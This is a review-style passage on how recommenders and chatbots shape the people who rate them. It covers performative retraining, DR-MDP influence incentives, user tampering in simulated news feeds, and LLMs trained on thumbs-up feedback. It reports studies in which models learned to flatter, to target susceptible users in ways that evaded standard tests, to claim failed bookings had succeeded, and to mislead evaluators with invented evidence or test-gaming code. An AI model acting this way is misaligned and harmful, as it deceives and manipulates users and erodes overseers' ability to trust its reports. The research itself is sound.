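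When the user's tastes adjust gradually, the timing of retraining can decide the outcome. Suppose the person in the two-item example has never seen A, and each week A's click rate closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.3 + 0.6p. The service shows A 40 per cent of the time, which would eventually raise its click rate to 0.54. After one week the rate is only 0.35, so a service that retrains weekly drops A and stays with B. A service that waits nine weeks measures a rate of 0.51 and switches to A permanently. Both services have the same objective and start with the same user, but they end up with opposite policies and give the user opposite tastes.

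Rank and colleagues compare three schedules. *Repeated retraining* updates the policy every round. *Delayed repeated retraining* keeps each policy in place for several rounds, until the environment has nearly settled, and then trains only on the latest data. Their method, *mixed delayed repeated retraining*, also waits, but trains on data from all the rounds since the last update, so it needs less data from each. By their formula, waiting ten rounds with a typical setting (a mixing parameter of 1.2) cuts the data needed per round by about four-fifths. The saving is greatest when the environment changes slowly, because earlier rounds still resemble the latest one. In their simulations, the mixed method also converged significantly faster than the other two.

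*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) avoids the wait by estimating where the population will end up. In the two-item example, the service would extrapolate from the first few weeks of clicks. This works only if the early response reliably predicts the later one. If people get bored before their tastes change lastingly, the extrapolation will be in the wrong direction.

### Reaching the optimal policy

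Retraining stops at stable policies because it compares actions while holding the person fixed. A method that aims for the optimum has to estimate how the person would change as well. In the two-item example, the slope of the average reward is

(0.6p − 0.2) + 0.6p.

The bracketed term is the current difference between the two click rates, and ordinary retraining uses only this term. The second term, 0.6p, is the service's gain from the person coming to like A more when it is shown more often. At p = 0.25 the bracketed term is −0.05 and the second term is 0.15, so retraining drops A, whereas a system that follows the full slope shows more of it.

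Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the equivalent of this full slope for reinforcement learning and build an algorithm on it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope by trial. Their algorithm tries pairs of slightly different policies, measures what each earns after the environment has responded, and uses the differences to work out which direction raises the reward. It then moves part of the way towards the policy that this estimate favours. (Estimating people's responses from records that already exist is a harder problem.)

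Following the slope may not reach the highest peak if the reward has several. Below p = 1/6, the full slope is also negative, so the system ends at p = 0, as it does with retraining. Chen and Huang therefore also add a penalty, mainly one based on entropy, which rewards randomness in the policy. They prove that if the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response, every point where the slope is zero is optimal for the penalised objective. The two-item example shows this effect with the squared penalty.

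| Method | Start at p = 0.1 | Start at p = 0.25 | Start at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | p = 0, reward 0.5 | p = 0, reward 0.5 | p = 1, reward 0.9 |
| Retraining with penalty (λ = 1) | p = 0.57, reward 0.58 | p = 0.57, reward 0.58 | p = 0.57, reward 0.58 |
| Following the full slope | p = 0, reward 0.5 | p = 1, reward 0.9 | p = 1, reward 0.9 |
| Following the full slope with penalty (λ = 1) | p = 1, reward 0.9 | p = 1, reward 0.9 | p = 1, reward 0.9 |

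The two penalty methods in the table have the same objective and are applied to the same person. The one that takes its own influence into account always ends up showing only A, and by then the person has come to prefer A.

Chen and Huang's guarantee has conditions that are hard to meet with people. The response must be smooth, and every state must come up often enough under every policy. If a person's past exposure is part of the state, a service that never shows A must still regularly have users who have seen a lot of it. Each trial also has to last long enough for people to respond, and it changes the people being measured.

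### Adding changes from outside

In all these models, people change only because of the system. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside causes. In round t, the data come from a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

D(θ) is the distribution of data that responds to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that changes for other reasons, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. If αₜ is always at least α, the condition for retraining to work relaxes to ε < μ/((1 − α)β).

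Outside influence can therefore stabilize the loop. In the film example, ratings diverged when each extra star in the displayed prediction raised them by 1.2 stars. If a quarter of the ratings come from people who never see the prediction, the effective response is 0.9 stars and the loop converges. But the stable model now moves whenever Pₜ does. Lee and Zrnic show that the total loss from lagging behind the stable model is at most a constant plus a multiple of the distance it moves. Retraining on recent data works well only when outside conditions change slowly.

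The theorem assumes strong convexity. Without it, a temporary outside event can have a permanent effect. Suppose A is a football podcast, and half of the person's response to it depends on whether a World Cup is on. That half has a click rate of 0.3 in normal times and 0.9 during the tournament, while the other half follows 0.3 + 0.6p as before. A's overall click rate is then 0.3 + 0.3p in normal times and 0.6 + 0.3p during the tournament. A service that starts with B stays with B until the World Cup, when A's rate jumps to 0.6 and the service switches. After the tournament, A's rate is still 0.6 because the person now hears A all the time, so the service never switches back.

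### Assumptions that are doubtful for people

The convergence theorems for a single model or policy assume that people respond weakly and smoothly to changes in it. Farina and Perdomo call these restrictions "patently false in practice", because people and institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. People's own decisions, such as canceling a subscription, can be just as abrupt. Mandal adds that the sensitivity of an environment is hard to verify. An engineer would have to know how people respond to policies that nobody has deployed. Even if a company measures only small responses to small changes, a larger change could still cause a sudden response.

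The assumption that people have no memory is wrong for many of the effects that matter here. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political views on X that switching off the algorithm did not undo. The gradual models are more realistic, but Rank and colleagues still assume that under a fixed policy, the environment converges to the same limit from any starting point. This assumption fits satiation, which fades, but not biased assimilation, in which two listeners who start on opposite sides of neutral move further apart under the same policy.

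The people a company trains a model on may also react to it differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that a company trains on a sample of users and then releases to the whole population. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true while the population's reactions make them false. The limits they prove on the resulting error grow with the share of people who react. They illustrate the trade-off with employment records from Germany, where job centres use predictions to decide who gets training. The more people a centre sends on courses, the less it can learn from its records about how well the model would do elsewhere. A recommender that has strongly shaped its first million users has the same difficulty predicting the tastes of the next million.

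## When the reward favours changing the person

In the two-item example, the service earned its highest reward by making the person like item A. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether we use the person's judgement from before they had seen A or from after they came to prefer it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposed a model that can represent both judgements.

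### A model with changing rewards

A *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set of external states s, such as the list of posts a person has seen;
- a set of *cognitive states* θ that the person can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which cover changes in the person as well as changes in the external state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

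The cognitive state includes everything in the person that affects how they evaluate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues use this broad term because current methods of learning rewards from people cannot separate these influences. For example, someone who has just eaten will rate an offer of breakfast poorly, but it is debatable whether their preferences have changed.

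One could instead add θ to the state and use a single reward function that depends on it, which would turn the model back into an ordinary MDP. But the designer would still have to decide which θ should judge each action. The obvious choice is the one the person is in at the time, which gives the *real-time reward*:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A recommender that maximises clicks over time roughly maximises this sum, because every click comes from the person as they are at that moment. The sum is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

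To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing, as the comparison. A policy influences the person if the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on has a different probability distribution than it would under inaction. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences the person, so there is no such incentive if even one of those policies does not.

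This definition includes influence that is only a side effect of earning reward. It also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for a news feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The conspiracy example

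Suppose an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob's reward for each action depends on his views at the time.

| Bob's views when the system acts | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

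The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob judges it. Every later one scores +100 because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 10H, while showing a conspiracy theory at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Horizon | Doing nothing throughout | Showing conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
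| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Changing Bob therefore yields more reward than not changing him when the horizon is three steps or longer. If the system discounts future rewards instead of stopping at a fixed step, changing him yields more reward for any discount factor above 0.55. The music service of Matveev and colleagues used 0.9.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores are wrong. If the original Bob objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist for the rest of his life, his score for the first step should be far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his scores for the same reason, and the original Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is hard to justify.

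In another of their examples, both versions of the person prefer inaction, but real-time reward still favours influence. In state 0, the person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to an influencing action. In state 1, they give 25 to inaction and 20 to the influencing action. Influence puts them in state 1, where they score everything 20 points higher. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25. This is like a restaurant getting a diner drunk because drunk diners give every dish a higher score, even though the diner, drunk or sober, would rather it didn't.

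However, an influence incentive is not necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's example in a story about Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of changing Diana but not of changing Bob, although the two DR-MDPs are mathematically identical. The model can therefore show that a reward favours changing someone, but not whether the change is good for them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, argues that an AI system's proper aim is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count.

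### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's example suggests a more general rule, which Carroll and colleagues prove for permanent changes. Their theorem covers a finite DR-MDP in which every action has a certain outcome and the person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed. One particular action, taken in a state that the system can reach, changes the person permanently. Let r̄(changed) be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns from the changed person. Let r̄(original) be the highest long-run average that any policy can earn without changing them. If

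r̄(changed) − r̄(original) > ε

for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if a permanent change makes the person even slightly more rewarding on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

This happens because changing the person loses reward once but gains reward at every later step. If the change loses C points and then gains g points per step, it makes up the loss after about C/g steps. A change that loses 100 points and gains 1 point per step takes about 100 steps to make up the loss. If it gains only 0.01 points per step, it takes about 10,000 steps, which may be longer than any real system's horizon.

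The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's example because he recovers when the system does nothing. Its reasoning still applies, since the system can keep him a conspiracy theorist by continuing to influence him. The permanence condition matters more when influence fades no matter what the system does, because the total reward gained from the influence may then never exceed the reward lost in exerting it.

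### Why short horizons are not safe either

The theorem seems to be a reason to use short horizons, and they do help against some kinds of influence. A system trained with a ten-step horizon can't learn a plan that takes twenty steps. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and rules none out. It can also give the system a reason to use influence that was already possible. For example, the system can change Bob in one step but has no reason to do so until the horizon reaches three.

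But a longer horizon also includes later harm. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later makes them distrust the feed. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 5 for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader is permanently disillusioned and gives 3 for news and 2 for clickbait. A system with a one-day horizon shows clickbait on the first day and news from then on. Its total reward over ten days is 35, whereas showing only news would have given 50.

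A one-step horizon therefore creates an influence incentive here, and a two-step horizon can remove it. A system that plans two days ahead compares clickbait followed by news, worth 11, with news followed by clickbait, worth 13. It shows news today and plans clickbait for tomorrow. The next day it makes the same comparison and postpones the clickbait again. However, if the system plans once for a fixed period of ten days, it shows clickbait on the tenth day, like the news app that turned sensational in its last five days.

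According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They suggest, as a hypothetical case, that a longer horizon may remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for encouraging addictive habits, which take longer to form and to produce reward. Whether real recommenders learn such strategies is an open question.

Some influence earns more than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward per step falls below zero.

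| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Doing nothing |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Doing nothing |

If the system has a horizon of ten steps, its designer could remove this incentive by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen. But a feed can influence people in many ways at once, and these differ in how much they reduce reward and how long they take to work. A horizon that removes one incentive may create another, so no horizon is safe in general.

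### Systems with longer horizons than they seem to have

A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers think. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as Carroll and colleagues say YouTube did in 2016. That prediction depends on what the recommender will show after the video, so its horizon can be longer than one step even though it chooses one video at a time and makes no plan. When engineers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, they estimate the long-run value of each choice under the current policy, and picking the highest value then improves the policy. Repeating these two steps is a standard reinforcement learning method called *policy iteration*, which converges to the best policy for the whole session if the predictions are accurate enough. Prediction errors, changing users and rules that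 add variety may weaken this effect in practice.

Krueger and colleagues show that the training procedure can have a similar effect. They study incentives for *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning changes in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a click predictor might drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than by chance, and *hidden* if it would not. An incentive can be present but hidden if training never connects the learner's behaviour with the later benefit.

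They built two very simple tests of whether an algorithm reveals such an incentive. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the intended solution gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25 by making the first number easier to predict.

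The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the next step and defect. Here cooperation counts as failure, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to change its future environment.

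Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method, learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still ignored the future, but selection depended on the later effects of its actions. Learners that had cooperated in the previous step had higher rewards when the selection took place, so they were more likely to survive.

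Selection over a longer period is only part of the explanation, because some populations failed even with a replacement after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picks up a correlation between cooperation and high rewards, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero can make the same mistake without any population. It failed in 10 of 30 runs when they set up its starting conditions specially, but otherwise it always defected.

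The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates and then moves, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that cooperated. This reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

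Context swapping had no clear effect on how much a simulated news recommender changed its users' interests or the mix of users. The simulation by Krueger and colleagues had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. Recommenders with population-based training also caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, but only above 60 per cent accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping didn't help because the copies of the environment drift apart, so a recommender that suits one copy's users may not suit another's.

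### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues' recommender learned to predict clicks, not to plan. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system that plans a whole series of recommendations. They define *user tampering* by comparing a world where recommendations affect what people want to see later with one where they don't. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, the policy it learns in the first world makes a different recommendation than the policy the same training would produce in the second.

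This definition is narrower than that of Carroll and colleagues. A feed that shows popular posts may influence people by polarising them, but it isn't exploiting user tampering if it would have learned to show the same posts without that effect.

User tampering also differs from *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the rule that calculates its reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a click always earns 1 point, but the system changes how likely the user is to click, which is part of the environment's transition probabilities. They argue that most proposed remedies for reward tampering therefore don't work for user tampering. Those remedies require that the hidden quantity not affect the next state, but a recommender's state is largely a record of clicks, which reflect the user's hidden opinions.

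In their simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Its only inputs are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked. The five simulated users start with different probabilities of clicking.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
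| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, showing left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this rule on social media studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Centrist users' click probabilities don't change.

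They trained the system with Q-learning and then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With the left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing posts to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with the right-wing users, and it gave the centrist user what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

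An example with invented numbers shows how this plan gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post by 10 per cent of its current value. Showing 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If seven right-wing posts come first, they get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the probability to the maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

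Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a baseline that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then kept to the source with the best record. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a system can do well without tampering. But about a third of its random recommendations to a left-wing user would be right-wing posts, so the baseline also polarised people by accident and isn't a clean comparison. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. Its simulated recommenders avoided manipulation and still generated engagement when limited to a safe range of preference shift.

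### Are these results built in?

These simulations are not evidence that real people would change in this way, because the researchers chose how the simulated people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and Krueger and colleagues state that shift happens in their recommender "by construction".

However, they are evidence about learning algorithms. Krueger and colleagues used the same environment and matched random starting points with and without population-based training, so the extra change in users came from the training method. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not tell their system to polarise anyone, and its data contained no direct measure of opinion. It still learned to give up early clicks and to use opposite strategies for left-wing and right-wing users, because this earned more clicks in total.

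The objection is stronger on the size of the effect. For the strong-left user, replacing one left-wing post with a right-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. Over 30 recommendations, the replacement makes up for this loss only if it makes the user at least 2.6 per cent more likely to click on each later left-wing post. Over 300 recommendations, an increase of about 0.25 per cent is enough if it lasts. If the effect fades by a tenth after each recommendation, even an initial increase of 5 per cent never makes up for the loss, however many recommendations follow.

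The choice of algorithm also limits what we can infer about real platforms from the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Large recommenders rely on neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might miss a tampering strategy even if it would increase the reward. They also have to learn about millions of varied people from noisy records, whereas the simulated system could be trained on the same five users as many times as necessary.

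The experiments on real feeds measured average changes in attitudes, so they can't show whether tampering would increase the reward there. A system that maximises clicks would gain from changing someone only if the extra clicks that person made later outweighed the clicks the system gave up to change them.

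## Language models trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot writes its own replies, often with access to notes on earlier conversations, so it can tailor a reply to the person who will rate it. Its training text also contains many examples of people flattering and persuading one another. This gives it an advantage over Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which had to learn by trial and error what influenced its five users.

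### How ratings and conversations enter training

Many chat services let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These marks are harder to use than the comparisons in RLHF because each one judges a single reply on its own. Developers can train a reward model to predict the marks and combine its score with other rewards. They can also use *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization*, or KTO, which needs only replies labelled good or bad. KTO makes the good replies more probable and the bad ones less probable, relative to a copy of the model from before training.

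Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why training on users' ratings appeals to companies. The ratings cost nothing and keep arriving, satisfied users come back, and the ratings can help to tailor replies to each person. The researchers name the makers of Replika and Chai, two companion chatbots, as among the few companies publicly known to train on some form of user feedback.

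The conversations themselves also contain feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write that developers typically discard it, and propose a way to use it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in the original reply. The training signal for each word is

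log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it).

If the complaint lowers the probability of the second word, "water", from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open-weight models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on an instruction-following test and from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a general test of answer quality. A smaller version improved on both tests but got worse at maths and coding. The users in those conversations were talking to older OpenAI models, and nobody collected new conversations with the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that users' follow-up messages are useful for training, but it doesn't test what happens when users respond to the trained model and it learns from their responses.

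Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward function. This is desirable if the user is pointing out a bug, but less so if the user is objecting to an unwelcome truth, because the method has no separate standard for distinguishing the two.

### Paid raters and users

Paid raters typically hardly know the model they are rating, and the model has no information about them. It can therefore learn only what wins approval from raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that when users give the ratings, their messages and stored notes give the model information about them, so it can also learn what wins approval from particular kinds of people.

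Users also return to chatbots, and the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a sycophantic chatbot can change where they would turn for advice. If a company trained its next model on such users' ratings, it would be training on judgements that the previous model had helped to form.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

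OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the ratings, so they probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this has not been proven.

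Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Because this trial measured whether users liked the model, it couldn't detect a fault that they liked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead with the release.

Flattery continued after the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published later in 2025, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from ratings. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after training on ordinary text.

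### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings by training models almost entirely on them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments.

| Setting | Situation | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Encourage the habit |
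| Booking help | A booking fails where the user can't see it | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals their opinion | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the model replied to new starting prompts while another language model played the user and scored every reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

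The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training. At the start it behaved well in nearly all conversations, except some about risky actions. It was already fairly quick to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a restaurant's reservation system returned an error and an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model told the user that it had booked the table.

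This happened even though the method does not deliberately explore new behaviour. It samples replies and reinforces the ones that score well, so small differences between ordinary replies were enough to start the process. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, as did Llama in early tests with a training method other than KTO.

The simulated users are the weakest part of the experiment. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience. In three of the four settings, Llama itself played the user. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen rather than how often it does, and that it's enough if a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind. This defence is reasonable if training can pick out such a minority.

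### When two users in a hundred are susceptible

Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users gave high scores to replies that approved of their harmful habit, and the others did not. The model saw notes about each user that hinted at which kind they were, for example by mentioning a tendency to trust the chatbot's advice without question. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other users appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users almost as badly when they were rare as when they were common.

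Suppose, for example, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Average score with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 3.12 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.92 |
| Encourage susceptible users, advise the rest honestly | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only a tenth of a point, which a developer might not notice. But it raises each susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9, and the model learns from that difference. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the experiment, suggests that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share. If susceptible users give two per cent of a million ratings, the model still gets 20,000 examples from them.

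A model can also learn to target susceptible users from hints that have nothing to do with gullibility. In the 2025 version of the paper, Williams and colleagues added tests in which half of the users were susceptible. In one, the only hint was whether the notes associated the user with red or blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before. In two others, they removed the notes and made the opening messages differ only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely largely on what the user wrote next. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

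A model can be expected to make more mistakes of this kind when each one loses fewer points. With the scores above, encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If other users took off just 1 point, it would raise the expected score whenever the chance that the user is susceptible was above one in six.

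Standard tests did not detect the targeted behaviour. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored 0.13 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.14 before training, and 0.10 on a toxicity test, compared with 0.12. The test questions don't include the hints that trigger the behaviour.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data and adding safety examples helped only partly. Filters caught open encouragement more easily than subtle steering, and in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them instead. Adding safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so the better scores could give developers false confidence.

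### One rating, three possible causes

A thumbs-up doesn't reveal why the user gave it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a trip to Lisbon, and the booking fails. The chatbot could still earn a good rating in three ways:

- *Persuasion*: it convinces the user that they would rather stay at home.
- *Flattery*: it admits the failure, but praises the user's wonderful taste in cities.
- *Hidden failure*: it tells the user that the trip is booked.

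Only persuasion clearly changes what the person wants. The flattered user still wants to go to Lisbon, and the compliment works because they already enjoyed praise. The deceived user has a new false belief, which would count as part of the "cognitive state" in a DR-MDP, but they still judge answers by the same standard. They will withdraw their approval when they reach the airport. The persuaded user may never withdraw theirs, so a rating collected after the travel date would reveal the hidden failure but not the persuasion.

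The categories can overlap over time. Flattery can exploit people's liking for praise and also change their beliefs. In the 2025 study of personal conflicts, agreeable replies left people more certain that they were in the right.

Most of what Williams and colleagues observed was flattery or hidden failure. In the therapy setting, the susceptible users consistently reward approval of something they were already inclined to do. The notes describe these users as gullible, which makes the setting look like a case of persuasion, but the 2025 paper points out that they aren't gullible in how they rate. The political setting works the same way. Persuasion is clearest where the model nudges an undecided user towards a risky action or talks someone out of a booking.

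Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those in values. They add that one could also describe their settings mathematically as changing the user's reward function. Under either description, the evidence is mainly about models exploiting weaknesses that users already have.

### Evaluators who miss more errors

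The best evidence from real people concerns hidden failure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes them look better. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check the evaluators' judgments as well as the models' answers.

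The 35 people hired to judge the answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 computer science and engineering students hired to judge the programs had ten. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
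|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: earlier human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: public votes on chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first case, the evaluators ended up judging answers worse than chance. If the model's accuracy did not change in that case, then out of every 100 answers, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones, so they made about 16 more mistakes while approval rose by only about 6.

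The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, picked out fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In one example, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

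Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The flawed reward seems to be the cause, because models trained on the true answers became more accurate and misled people far less often.

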